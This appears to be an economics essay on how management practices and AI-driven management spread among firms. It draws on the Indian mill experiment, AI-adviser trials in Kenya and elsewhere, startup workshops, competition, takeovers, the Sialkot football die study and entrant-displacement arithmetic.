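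The treated plants gained 35 percentage points by 2011 but had lost 14 of them, or 40% of the gain, by 2017. Bloom and colleagues convert this to a loss of about 6% a year. If plants lose 6% of the remaining gain each year, 54% of it would be left after ten years, so a gain of 35 points would shrink to 19. Half of the gain would be gone in a little over 11 years.

The annual rate of loss depends on the start date chosen. The 6% rate spreads the loss over eight years, but the 2017 visit came, on average, seven years after the consultants' intensive work ended. Over seven years, the same loss is 7% a year, which would leave 48% of the gain after ten years. The control plants lost their smaller gain at about 13% a year, which would leave a quarter of it after ten years.

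A constant rate of loss is also a simplification. The plants gave up some practices entirely and kept others without exception, so losses should slow once the fragile practices are gone. The 54% figure is probably too pessimistic for practices like preventive maintenance, and may be too optimistic for those that need a busy manager's daily attention and have no obvious link to keeping the machines running.

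Losses of this kind limit how far a practice can spread as well as how long it lasts. Suppose that each year 10% of the firms without a practice adopt it, and 6% of the firms with it drop it. Use stops growing when 62.5% of firms have the practice, because at that saturation level as many firms drop it as adopt it. If only 2% of non-users adopt it each year, the saturation level falls to 25%. So a useful practice could stay rare indefinitely if firms adopt it slowly and drop it at a moderate rate, and a forecast that counts only new adopters would overestimate how far it spreads.

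### Evidence from other countries

Smaller firms that received less help seem to have lost their gains faster. Bloom and colleagues cite two experiments, one with tailors in Ghana and one on management training in Tanzania, in which firms gradually dropped their new practices over the following three years. This fits the rapid loss in the Indian control plants. Practices may support one another, so that each is less useful to a firm that has only a few. For example, a mill can't manage its stock scientifically until it records every delivery of yarn. But there were only six control plants, so the difference in India could also be due to chance.

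The *American Economic Review* has retracted the most prominent evidence of more durable gains, *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli 2019). The article studied a 1950s programme in which the United States organised training trips for Italian managers and supplied Italian companies with modern machines. An unexpected budget cut excluded some firms, which allowed a comparison with the firms that stayed in. The article reported that firms whose managers made the trip performed better for at least 15 years. Bloom and colleagues had cited an earlier version as evidence that management improvements can last, so their own follow-up now has less support from other research than it appeared to have in 2018.

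### What it costs to transfer a practice

The Indian project cost $1.3 million, or roughly $75,000 for each treated plant and $20,000 for each control plant. Setting these costs against the change in practices gives a rough price for good management:

| | Control plants: diagnosis and light advice | Treated plants: diagnosis and four months of help |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per plant | $20,000 | $75,000 |
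| Gain by 2011 | 12 points | 35 points |
| Cost per point gained | About $1,700 | About $2,100 |
| Gain remaining in 2017 | 4 points | 21 points |
| Cost per remaining point | $5,000 | About $3,600 |

The short diagnosis looked more cost-effective in 2011 but less so by 2017, because so little of its effect had lasted. The last row depends heavily on the six control plants. If they had kept 6 points instead of 4, the two methods would have cost about the same. Still, an evaluation that stopped after two or three years would have favoured the cheaper method, and for some time most evidence on AI advice for managers will cover an even shorter period.

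The project also got its consulting cheaply, because the consultancy charged half its commercial rates, gave its partners' time free and saved money by working on many plants at once. A firm hiring the same help on its own would have paid about $250,000. If that raised a single plant's profit by the estimated $325,000 a year, the firm would have recovered its money in about nine months. But the owner would have had to pay before seeing any results, and a bank would have been reluctant to lend against something as intangible as advice. Most owners also didn't know their plants were badly run, so they had no reason to look for a consultant.

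## Does AI remove the information barrier?

The consultants in the Indian experiment soon told the mill owners about every practice they had not heard of, but the owners still doubted that many of them would be profitable. A firm needs more than the knowledge that a practice exists. For example, the owner of a bakery whose oven keeps breaking down has to know that other firms check their machines for worn parts on a schedule. She also has to realise that her bakery loses more days to breakdowns than it should, and work out whether regular checks make sense for a single oven and which parts to look at. Then someone has to do the checks every week, including the busy weeks.

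A cheap, competent AI adviser makes it much easier for owners to learn that a management practice exists, and it can help some of them see where the practice fits. There is little evidence so far that it shows owners their firms are behind or gets the practice implemented.

### Finding out that a practice exists

Advice from people is scarce and expensive. *The Impact of Publicly Funded Small Business Advisory Services* (2026) examines government-supported centres that advise small American firms. In northern California, an hour of advice cost $230.60 on average in 2023, and the median client used two hours a year, worth about $460. Being 20 miles closer to a centre added only nine minutes of advice a year, so distance explains little of the low use.

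AI advice costs far less than most business training. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Kenya that gave half of 640 small business owners an AI adviser. Otis and colleagues estimated in an early draft that the adviser cost a few dollars per owner, while most training costs hundreds.

Besides its low cost, AI advice is easier to use than free written advice, which has existed for a long time but which few people read. The other half of the Kenyan owners got a free business guide, with regular reminders to use it. Only one of the 640 owners mentioned the guide when describing changes to the business, but about 85% of those with the AI adviser asked it at least one question. Readers of a guide have to find the relevant page themselves, while the bakery owner can type that her oven has failed again without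 ever having heard of preventive maintenance.

Providing information solves only part of the problem. In the Indian mills, ignorance accounted for about a quarter of the missing practices at the start, so most would still have been missing without it.

### Recognising that one's own firm is behind

The World Management Survey has asked managers to rate how well their firm is run on a scale from 1 to 10, excluding their own performance. Most rate it well above the middle of the scale, and their ratings are only weakly related to interviewers' scores. Measurement error alone cannot explain this weak relation. Even if half the variation in measured scores were error, as on the American form, ratings from managers who knew the truth would still have a correlation of about 0.7 with those scores.

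In its literature review, PEDL (2017), a research programme on firms in low-income countries, similarly found that managers often seem not to know how well their firm is managed, what good management consists of, or both.

A chatbot alone does little to remove the information barrier, because an owner who thinks her firm is well run has no reason to ask for advice. If she does ask, its advice depends on her account of the business. The Kenyan adviser had no information about an owner beyond the owner's messages. If the baker writes that her oven breaks down "now and then", a chatbot can't tell that it breaks down twice as often as ovens at other bakeries.

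AI that can read a firm's accounts and compare them with those of similar firms could do more. A World Bank team is testing something close to this in Indonesia. Its registration, *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (2026), cites evidence that entrepreneurs often overestimate their managerial and technological abilities and therefore adopt too little technology. The team plans to divide 600 unregistered firms equally into four groups, which get an AI assistant, business software, both or neither. Firms that get at least one tool also receive phone messages comparing them with their industry, so the trial will not show how much the comparison achieves by itself. The final survey is due in 2027.

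### Choosing advice that fits: the Kenyan trial

The Kenyan adviser ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when the trial began in 2023, and owners reached it through WhatsApp. The researchers told it what small Kenyan businesses are like and instructed it to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. An owner who needed money would therefore hear about informal savings groups rather than venture capital.

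The researchers recruited owners through Facebook advertisements. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Most made between $15 and $340 a month in profit. A computer grouped the owners by gender and past performance, then randomly assigned them to the adviser or the guide. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed the owners four times about revenue and profit, and 97% completed all four surveys.

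The team combined revenue and profit into one index, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely businesses differ:

| Owners | Effect of the AI adviser | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | No detectable change |
| Below-median performance before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8% to 10% lower |
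| Above-median performance before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | 15% higher |

The estimated loss for weaker businesses is about 8% in the revised working paper and nearly 10% in the abstract of the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*.

The loss among weak businesses is better established than the gain among strong ones. If the percentages scale with the index, the interval for weak businesses is a loss of about 3% to 13%, while the interval for strong businesses runs from a loss of about 2% to a gain of about 30%.

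The split is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had announced in advance that they would compare strong and weak performers, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1.3% of the time. They had also planned to compare men with women, and people who had used ChatGPT before with those who hadn't, and found no difference in either. Adjusting for three comparisons raises the 1.3% to about 4%.

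In experiments on narrow tasks, such as drafting press releases, AI has usually helped the weakest workers most. A weak writer can hand in the AI's draft almost unchanged, but a shop owner with two dozen AI suggestions still has to decide which to follow.

### Did the advice fail, or the choice of advice?

Otis and colleagues think that weaker owners chose the wrong suggestions. To rule out other explanations, they examined 4,810 messages to the adviser, its replies, and the owners' accounts of what they had changed.

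Strong and weak performers asked about similar things. Weak performers sent 18.6 messages on average and strong ones 15.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team trained a computer model to guess from an owner's questions whether the business was strong or weak. It was right 49.2% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the more common group. A model that used the adviser's replies did no better.

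The changes owners made did differ. Among weak performers without the adviser, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising as recent changes. Access to the adviser raised that share by 11.8 percentage points, although the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 23 points. Strong performers more often described changes specific to their business. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the researchers, describes a cybercafé that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that introduced a new detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

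The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the split itself. In their February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues attributed the split to weak performers seeking help with harder problems. They later analysed the same messages differently and dropped the idea.

If the extra 11.8% of weak performers who turned to discounts or advertising accounted for the whole 8% loss, each of them would have lost about two-thirds of their revenue, which is hard to believe. Either the keyword search missed most of the harmful changes, or owners who would have cut prices anyway cut them further. Weak performers may also have had less cash to carry out the better ideas, which would not be a failure of judgement.

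Similar advice can also be right for one business and wrong for another. Lowering prices without considering costs is poor advice for a shop with thin margins, even if a busier shop could use it. So the content of the advice was part of the problem, and a better adviser could fix some of it. The researchers suggest giving the AI more information about each business, including its finances.

### Trials with later models

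The Kenyan result comes from a 2023 model, used mostly by people who had never tried generative AI. Current models are much better at asking for missing facts and can work through a set of accounts, so the losses among weak businesses could well be smaller today. No trial has shown this yet, and the trial registry has no results for the three trials below, in Uganda, Chile and Britain.

Anderson (2026), *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, is the closest successor to the Kenyan study. It registers a trial with 332 small businesses in Kampala, half of which have access to an AI mentor designed to help them understand customers and increase demand. Access began in November 2025 and was due to end on November 15, 2026, and the study runs to the end of 2027. The sample is about half the size of the Kenyan study's. If the data are equally noisy, the trial has slightly less than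 an even chance of detecting a difference in effects between strong and weak businesses as large as the one in Kenya. Finding no difference would therefore not show that newer models had solved the problem.

*AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025) set out to test a short online course with about 900 very small businesses in Chile. The course teaches record-keeping, stock management, marketing and financial planning through examples of what to ask an AI.

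*AI Adoption* (Aristidou, 2025) describes a planned British trial of 300 to 400 small and medium-sized firms, which are more relevant to a forecast. All the firms attend a half-day workshop. Some then get nothing more, some get an AI tool for a year, and some get the tool plus nine months of consulting on how to use it. Comparing the two groups that get the tool should show how much of the difficulty lies in putting AI to use. However, each of those groups would have only about 50 firms, so the trial could detect only a very large difference.

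Two smaller results are available, but neither measures profits against a comparison group. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI tool called Vantage scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for students who didn't, though better plans may not lead to better businesses. The comparison included only 52 students, 16 of them without the tool, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

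The other result comes from MAIA's *AI business coaching*, the website of an AI coach that small businesses and farmers in Latin America use over WhatsApp. In a survey of 102 Colombian coffee farmers, the share with a formally registered business rose from 2% to 17% while they were using the coach, and 55% said they had made changes it recommended. Some farmers might have registered without the coach.

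### Seeing where AI fits: the startup experiment

An owner may know what AI can do and still not see where to use it in her own firm. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) calls this the mapping problem and tests it with 515 young companies in a startup programme.

All the startups got access to leading AI models and technical training. In *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a blog summary of the paper, Buteau values the credits and software at about $25,000 per startup and describes weekly three-hour training sessions. The two groups differed in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. The control group studied general business topics, such as how to define a customer. The treated group studied how other companies had reorganised around AI. One example was a company that had automated all eight steps of collecting payment from customers, rather than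 using AI only to draft the reminder emails.

Treated startups found 44% more uses for AI, or about 2.7 more each, which implies roughly nine uses compared with six. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment.

The evidence for the extra uses is stronger than the evidence for the extra revenue. The team's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), lists the number of AI uses as a primary outcome and revenue as a secondary one. The paper's abstract gives no confidence interval for the 1.9x revenue figure and reports that the gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. The typical startup may therefore have gained much less than that figure suggests. For example, if 100 startups would each have earned $1,000 and the workshops led two of them to earn $45,000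 more, average revenue would be 1.9 times as high even if the other 98 gained nothing.

thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, a critique written with AI assistance, quotes a chart in which 46.6% of treated startups had revenue, compared with 48.1% of the others. Only about a third had any at the beginning, so the chart probably shows a later stage. If so, the workshops did not increase the number of startups earning money, and the gain came from how much some of them earned. thinkingaides also points out that the team counted completed tasks without measuring their quality.

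Attrition is higher than the 1.6% Buteau reports, because that figure cannot include startups that left before the final sample of 515 was set. The team had enrolled 585, so 70 startups, or 12%, are missing from the analysis. According to thinkingaides, the analysis included startups that filed at least one progress report after the start. The final groups had 255 and 260 members, which suggests that similar numbers dropped out of each, though the kinds of startup that left could still differ between the groups.

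The experiment is weak evidence about the size of the effect in ordinary firms. These founders had chosen to join an AI programme, and many had little to reorganise. A founder who learns that AI can collect payments can change the process within days, whereas an established wholesaler has staff, contracts and old software to deal with. Ten weeks is also too short to tell whether the gains last. The team planned to check whether the startups were still operating six months after the programme, but the paper came out too early to include the results.

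The mapping problem is probably at least as common among ordinary firms. AEO's *The Main Street AI Paradox*, a brief on small American businesses, argues that owners need help seeing where AI fits the work they already do, and that raising awareness isn't enough. Many firms told the Census Bureau that AI did not apply to them, and some of them may have this problem.

Access to a capable AI adviser did not solve the problem by itself. The control group had leading AI models and could have asked them where else in the company to use AI, yet it found fewer uses than founders who had seen worked examples. However, an AI adviser could present the same case studies at almost no cost, starting with companies similar to the user's. So this part of the barrier could shrink quickly if suppliers design their products to do that, and more slowly if they wait for users to ask.

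### Carrying it out

MAIA's developers say that traditional courses teach small firms 20 to 30 practices, but owners put only one or two into use. They conclude, "The constraint is not knowledge. It is implementation." They have an interest in saying so, but their product is a sensible attempt to address the problem. The coach picks one change a week, supplies materials such as a sign or a price calculation, and asks within 24 hours how it went. Such reminders could help the baker keep up her weekly checks, but someone still has to do them.

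Some owners also don't want to hand work over to AI. According to Buteau's *ai delegation is a management choice not a capability test*, Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning studied 199 startup founders and found that willingness to delegate to AI mattered as much as beliefs about what it could do. Better models would change founders' beliefs about AI more readily than their willingness to delegate to it.

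A software supplier or large platform can get round much of this by doing the work for its users. In *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025), an online retail platform built AI into its own processes, and the effect on sales ranged from zero to 16.3%, depending on the use. The platform didn't have to persuade thousands of shops to reorganise. This approach only works for jobs the platform controls, such as writing product pages, so it wouldn't change how a bakery runs its oven.

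How much AI spreads a useful practice depends on which parts of the information barrier it lowers, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 75% of firms know about the practice, 40% of those realise they need it, half of those see how it would fit, and half of those carry it out. Then 7.5% of firms use it. If AI told every firm about the practice, use would rise to 10%. If AI also raised the share that see how it would fit from half to three-quarters, use would reach 15%. Also doubling the share that realise they need it, to 80%, would raise use to 30%, but no published trial has shown an AI adviser doing that. Until one does, a forecast should assume that AI helps firms learn about practices and see how they would fit, but that firms recognise the need and carry out the change at close to past rates.

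## How do competition and ownership set the pace?

An owner can ignore good advice as long as she keeps enough customers. If a better-run bakery opens across the street, a baker with an unreliable oven may start checking it for worn parts, or she may lose trade until she shrinks or closes. Either way, average management quality rises. AI-driven management could likewise spread through the economy even if some owners never accept it, if competitors who do accept it take their business.

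### Splitting a rise in quality into its parts

Economists usually measure a country's management quality as a share-weighted sum, so that large firms count for more:

average quality = sum over all firms of (share of employment × management score)

Suppose a town has three bakeries, Ash, Birch and Cedar. Over five years, Ash grows without changing its practices, Birch improves, and Cedar closes. A new bakery, Dell, opens.

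| Bakery | At the start | Five years later | Effect on the average | Source of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40% of workers, score 4.0 | 50%, score 4.0 | 0.10 × (4.0 − 3.0) = +0.1 | Reallocation |
| Birch | 40%, score 2.5 | 40%, score 3.0 | 0.40 × (3.0 − 2.5) = +0.2 | Improvement within the firm |
| Cedar | 20%, score 2.0 | Closed | 0.20 × (3.0 − 2.0) = +0.2 | Exit |
| Dell | Not yet open | 10%, score 4.0 | 0.10 × (4.0 − 3.0) = +0.1 | Entry |
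| Town average | 3.0 | 3.6 | +0.6 | |

The method measures growth, entry and exit against the town's starting average of 3.0, so a bakery that grows raises the average only if it scores above 3.0. If a bakery changed both its size and its score, the method would use the average of its starting and final values. Birch's improvement accounts for a third of the rise, and the other two-thirds would have happened without it. We can split a rise in AI-driven management the same way by replacing each score with the share of a firm's work that AI manages.

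In *Management as a Technology?*, Bloom and colleagues apply a simpler version to a single point in time, comparing the plain average of firms' management scores with the average weighted by employment. For American firms, excluding multinationals, the plain average is 0.50 standard deviations and the weighted average is 0.90. The difference of 0.40 arises because better-run firms employ more people.

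### Pressure from competitors

Bloom and colleagues measured competition by profit margins, since a firm with strong rivals can't charge much more than its costs. They followed industries in richer countries over three periods between 2003 and 2013. When competition in an industry rose by one standard deviation, the unweighted average management score rose by 0.06 standard deviations and the weighted average by 0.11.

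The larger weighted figure fits the idea that competition also moves workers towards better-run firms, but the evidence is fairly weak. The weighted estimate was larger in only 84% of random resamplings of the data. When the team measured competition by imports from China instead, both figures were 0.05.

All of these effects are small. The three periods were only a few years apart, so the estimates probably miss slow changes. Still, the estimates give little reason to expect ordinary competition to quickly push badly run firms into using AI.

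Differences between regions are larger. A firm whose management score is one standard deviation higher employs 268 more people in the United States, but only 68 more in southern Europe. High tariffs, trade costs and strict employment rules are all associated with a weaker link between good management and firm size. In the Indian weaving industry, an extreme case, Bloom and colleagues attribute the many badly run mills partly to 50% tariffs on Chinese imports and to owners who would give senior jobs only to relatives.

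*Management and Firm Dynamism* (Bloom, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) estimates that weaker reallocation toward better-managed firms explains about a quarter of the average management gap between other countries and the United States, and most of the gap for Japan, Germany and Canada. If AI-driven management spreads in the same way, AI could manage a larger share of work in one country than in another whose typical firms are equally interested in AI, because the keenest firms grow faster in the first country.

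*Management and Firm Dynamism* replaces *Management as a Technology?* and revises two of its results. It lowers management's share of productivity gaps between countries from about 30% to about 20%. It also estimates that management practices decay by 5.9% a year, compared with 10% for machinery. The earlier version had management practices decaying faster than machinery. The new rate is close to the loss of about 6% a year in the Indian mills.

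### Owners and their heirs

*Management Practice and Productivity* (Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues, 2010) compared more than 4,000 firms and found that government-owned firms and family firms run by the founder's eldest son or grandson ranked lowest on management. This doesn't prove that heirs manage badly, because some firms may be in such poor shape that only a relative would take them on.

In *Dynastic family CEO successions lead to worse management*, Scur describes a study she and Renata Lemos did of 810 firms in 12 countries whose founders had handed over to either a relative or a professional manager. Founders with at least one son were about 30 percentage points more likely to choose a relative. For a given number of children, the number of sons is a matter of chance, so the researchers could use it to separate the effect of choosing a relative from the effect of the firm's condition.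 They estimate that choosing a relative lowers the management score by 0.8 standard deviations, which could reduce productivity by 5% to 10%.

The method assumes that having a son affects management only through who takes over. A founder who expects his son to inherit might also run the firm differently beforehand, which would bias the estimate. Still, 0.8 is several times larger than any of the effects of competition.

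Scur thinks that heirs often inherit an unspoken promise to keep their workers employed. Monitoring is worth paying for only if the boss will act on what it shows, and an heir who fires people damages the family's reputation. If she is right, cheap AI monitoring won't appeal much to firms run by heirs, because price was never the main obstacle. A family-owned gift shop might have little use for software that detects lateness if the owner would never dismiss the late assistant. AI that predicts when an oven will fail should be easier to accept.

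### Multinationals, private equity and takeovers

Plants owned by foreign multinationals score well in almost every country that Bloom and colleagues surveyed, even after allowing for their size, age and industry. This suggests multinationals can carry their practices abroad. Bloom and colleagues add that domestic firms probably improve too in countries where multinationals are common.

Private equity funds buy companies to resell them later. Bloom, Sadun and van Reenen (2015), in *Do Private Equity Owned Firms Have Better Management Practices?*, found that the firms these funds own were better managed than firms owned by families, other private owners or governments, and about as well managed as listed companies. The funds' firms were strongest at monitoring, the part of management that software can most easily support, so they may be among the earlier firms to let AI perform management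 tasks.

According to Buyouts' *PE top of the class for management*, Bloom told the trade publication EVCJ that private equity funds tend to buy badly managed companies rather than well-run ones. Firms that private equity had managed for at least three years had the best scores, which suggests that management improves after the purchase, although funds may also keep some kinds of firm longer than others.

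Takeovers in American manufacturing provide more direct evidence. In *Management and Firm Dynamism*, Bloom and colleagues looked at plants that changed owners between 2010 and 2015 and found that, on average, a plant's score moved by 31% of the gap between its new and old owners' scores. If a firm averaging 0.70 buys a plant from a firm averaging 0.50, the plant should gain about 0.06 by the end of the period. The true effect may be larger, because errors in the scores tend to make such relationships look weaker than they are.

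Better-managed firms also open, close, buy and sell more plants than other firms, and the plants they open start with better practices. These firms expand more than they contract, so their practices reach a growing share of workers.

International data on takeovers also show gains in performance. A buyer whose management score was one standard deviation higher raised the acquired firm's revenue by about 14% more. Liberty Street Economics' *How Firms Spread Good Management* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, reports that this effect took four years to appear. The better-managed buyers cut the acquired firms' capital fairly soon and their workforces later.

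Bloom and colleagues estimated the effect of takeovers on the whole economy by simulating it with and without them. Average management quality was 0.62 with takeovers and 0.54 without. Output differed by a similar proportion, about 15%. The simulation probably overstates the benefits of takeovers because it assumes each plant sets its own price, which leaves out the higher prices customers may face when rivals merge.

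Takeovers can bring AI-driven management to firms whose previous owners would never have adopted it. A chain that already uses AI to set its rotas can buy an independent shop and install the same software. Software may transfer faster than habits, but if AI-driven management takes as long to raise revenue as other practices did, takeovers in 2027 would have little effect on revenue before 2031.

### The footballs of Sialkot

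Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) designed a profitable new tool for football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, and gave it free to some of them. Most of those firms did not use it, even though Sialkot's football makers sell almost everything abroad in what looks like a competitive market. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* describes the experiment the researchers later ran to find out why.

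A standard football has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which a worker cuts from sheets of artificial leather with a metal cutting die and a press. Pentagons, unlike hexagons, cannot fit together without gaps, so cutting them wasted 20% to 24% of each sheet. The researchers' die arranged the pentagons more tightly, which raised the number per sheet from about 250 to at least 272.

The saving was about 1% of total costs, in an industry with average profit margins of 8%. Even if the new die doubled the time needed to cut pentagons, the median firm would save about $413 a month and recover the full cost of switching in 43 days.

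In May 2012, the team gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and expected them to adopt it quickly. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. The tool clearly worked, since one large firm that hadn't received a free die had bought 40 of them.

When the team asked the other firms why they weren't using the new die, the most common answer was that their employees resisted. More than 90% of firms paid cutters by the piece, with no reward for saving material. The die slowed cutters down while they learned to use it, so they would earn less and the owner would keep the savings. Some cutters told their owners that the die didn't work well. The large firm that bought 40 dies paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus.

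In September 2013, Atkin and colleagues tested this explanation on the 31 firms from the original group that were still in business. They reminded 16 of them about the benefits of the die. At the other 15, they also explained the pay problem to the owner and offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use the die. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted it. Within six months, five of the 13 in the bonus group had done so, and none in the reminder group had.

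The numbers are tiny, but if the offer had made no difference, all five adopters would have been in the bonus group only about 2% of the time. The two bonuses totaled $270, less than the median firm would save in a month, so they probably didn't work just by making the die cheaper. It is harder to tell how much the money and the explanation each mattered, since the same owners received both.

Owners could have paid such a bonus themselves. Atkin and colleagues suggest that either the owners didn't think of it or changing the pay system seemed more trouble than it was worth. Competition didn't force them to change, perhaps because a firm can survive for a long time with costs 1% higher than necessary.

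### Who loses from AI-driven management?

Owners in Sialkot relied on the cutters to tell them whether the die was any good, and the cutters had a reason to say it wasn't. Something similar could happen with AI, probably depending on the level of AI-driven management.

At the advice level, few people lose. A shop manager who asks a chatbot to draft a warning letter saves time and can take the credit. At the task level, software that writes the rota takes away some of her discretion, such as giving friends the good shifts. It also exposes shop assistants who keep arriving late. A plant manager who was stealing yarn from the Indian mills would have had an even stronger reason to dislike accurate stock records.

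If the owner of a chain asks a unit manager to try out an AI system that might replace her, she can truthfully report its mistakes and leave out that she made more. The remedy used in Pakistan would be expensive here, because a month's pay can compensate a cutter for a few slow weeks but not a manager for losing a career.

An owner who manages her own shop doesn't have this conflict, because she gets the savings herself. The conflict should be greatest in larger firms, where owners and senior executives depend on reports from middle managers. Those firms also have the most to gain from using one system at many sites. That gives them good reason to measure results directly, as an owner in Sialkot could have done by counting the pentagons cut from each sheet, instead of asking the people affected.

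This reasoning applies a result about cutting tools to a different technology, and there is still little direct evidence on managers who resist AI. In the OECD's survey, staff resistance was a common reason for not using algorithmic management, but that doesn't show whether managers or the workers they supervise were resisting.

### Do new firms built around AI speed things up?

A new firm has no middle managers to object and no old pay system to change. If AI makes such firms easier to start or better able to compete, it could speed up replacement even where existing firms refuse to adopt it.

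*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. It estimated what share of each startup's work generative AI could do, based on its employees' occupations, then compared startups with high and low shares before and after ChatGPT's release. A startup with a share of 100% would have cut employment by about 8%. The average share was 31%, which implies a cut of about 2.5%.

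The more exposed startups also became more likely to have high sales and to raise venture capital. Their code contributions rose by 64%, though this may exaggerate the gain, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code.

In the industries and states most exposed to AI, 6% more startups also formed, while the average size of all startups there fell by 4%. Total startup employment stayed about the same because jobs at the extra startups offset the losses at existing ones. Venture capital funds that had invested more in exposed markets made 7% more investments, with initial funding 12% smaller on average.

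These results cover the kind of startup that might attract venture capital, and more than a third of the sample was in information technology, so they are weak evidence about new bakeries or wholesalers. The cuts fell mainly on junior staff and people who carry out plans, while the share of managerial and senior jobs in exposed markets rose by half a percentage point, so the results also don't show AI taking over management.

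AI could increase or reduce market concentration. It should bring in more competitors by making it cheaper to enter a market. But large American firms are considerably more likely than small ones to use AI, and if it helps them more, they will take business from the rest. AI-driven management might then reach many workers quickly as the largest firms grow, but weaker competition might leave the remaining firms with less reason to change.

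### How long replacement alone would take

Suppose no existing firm ever adopts AI-driven management, and AI-managed entrants displace a fixed percentage of the remaining employment each year. At a rate of r, their share after t years is 1 − (1 − r)^t:

| Displaced each year | AI-managed share after 10 years | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 34 years | 114 years |
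| 5% | 40% | 14 years | 45 years |
| 10% | 65% | 7 years | 22 years |

Actual turnover suggests that even 2% is high for manufacturing. Bloom and colleagues calculate from Census data that new firms accounted for 9.29% of all jobs created in American manufacturing between 2010 and 2019. If manufacturers create new jobs equal to 10% of employment each year and cut a similar number, new firms would supply about 0.9% of all manufacturing jobs annually. Even if AI managed every new firm from its first day, AI-managed firms would take about 75 years to reach half of manufacturing employment.

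Existing firms also open new plants, and these create slightly more jobs than new firms do. All new plants account for about 20% of job creation, or 2% of employment a year on the same assumption. The 2% row therefore corresponds roughly to AI managing every newly opened factory, whoever owns it. The 5% row would require half of all new jobs, including those at old factories that expand, to be under AI-driven management, and the 10% row would require all of them to be.

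Manufacturing is a declining industry in America, and restaurants and shops probably come and go faster, so 2% a year from new firms alone might be realistic for the whole economy. The recent increase in startups makes little difference. Raising a 2% rate by 6% would cut the time to reach half of employment from 34 years to 32, and that overstates the effect because startups have also become smaller.

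Entrants with a large cost advantage would displace existing firms faster. If an AI-managed entrant needed only half as many workers for the same output, entrants that hired 2% of the workforce each year would displace about 4%, and existing firms would lose half of their jobs in 17 years. Turnover could also exceed past rates, because most past entrants had no such advantage. But for AI-managed entrants to reach half of employment within ten years, they would have to displace 6.7% of the remaining jobs every year, more than three times the rate at which new factories of all kinds have been adding jobs. A forecast of such rapid spread therefore has to assume that existing firms will adopt AI-driven management themselves or sell to owners who will.

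## Do skills and existing management quality decide which firms adopt AI?

If AI-driven management is to spread within a decade, most adopters will have to be existing firms, so it matters which of them adopt first. AI may be worth more to firms that already have good routines because it complements good management, or it may substitute for good management by supplying what badly run firms lack.

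Suppose two gift shops buy the same software for writing rotas. One already records its sales by the hour, so the software can put more staff on at busy times. The other keeps no such records, so the software can do little for it. In this case AI complements good management. But if the software also records sales, it substitutes for good management, and the disorganised shop probably gains more because its rota was worse to begin with.

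If AI complements good management, firms with high management scores should adopt first, gain more, and pull further ahead. If it substitutes for good management, firms with low scores should gain most and start to catch up. Most of the evidence on AI so far is about who adopts, but evidence on who gains is a better way to tell these cases apart, because the firms with the most to gain can also be the slowest to adopt. The Indian mills had much to gain from basic routines and still went 20 years without them.

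### The gap between America and Europe

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers in the United States, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands, with about 5,000 responses per country in mid-2025 and 3,000 in early 2026. The earlier figures for generative AI use at work, 43% in America and 32% in the six European countries, come from the second round. Within Europe, use ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. Time spent using AI differed more. Americans used it for 5.2% of their working hours, roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy.

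Across eight European countries, those with higher average management scores have a larger share of firms using AI. The correlation is 0.81, but with so few countries, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.25 and 0.96. The management scores also cover only manufacturers and date from 2013–14. Richer countries tend to have better management and more AI, so income could produce the same pattern.

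Comparisons within one country avoid that problem. Among British firms in late 2023, 2% of those in the bottom tenth for management quality used AI, compared with 20% of those in the top tenth. The ONS, which collected the data, found a similar relationship after allowing for firms' size, age, industry and region.

Bick and colleagues also asked workers whether their employer rewards good performance, promotes on performance rather than length of service, and acts when someone performs poorly. Workers who rated their employer one standard deviation higher on these practices were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. The same person answered both sets of questions, which is a weakness because an enthusiastic employee may think well of her employer and also be quick to try new tools.

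### What employers' encouragement explains

The answers about rewards and promotion stopped predicting AI use once the researchers allowed for whether the employer encouraged AI, provided tools and offered training. Among workers whose employer provided neither tools nor training, 47% used AI if the employer encouraged it, compared with 10% if it didn't. The rate was 21% among workers who had tools but no encouragement or training. Training made no difference once the researchers allowed for encouragement and tools. They conclude that well-managed firms actively promote AI rather than simply rewarding performance and waiting for staff to discover it.

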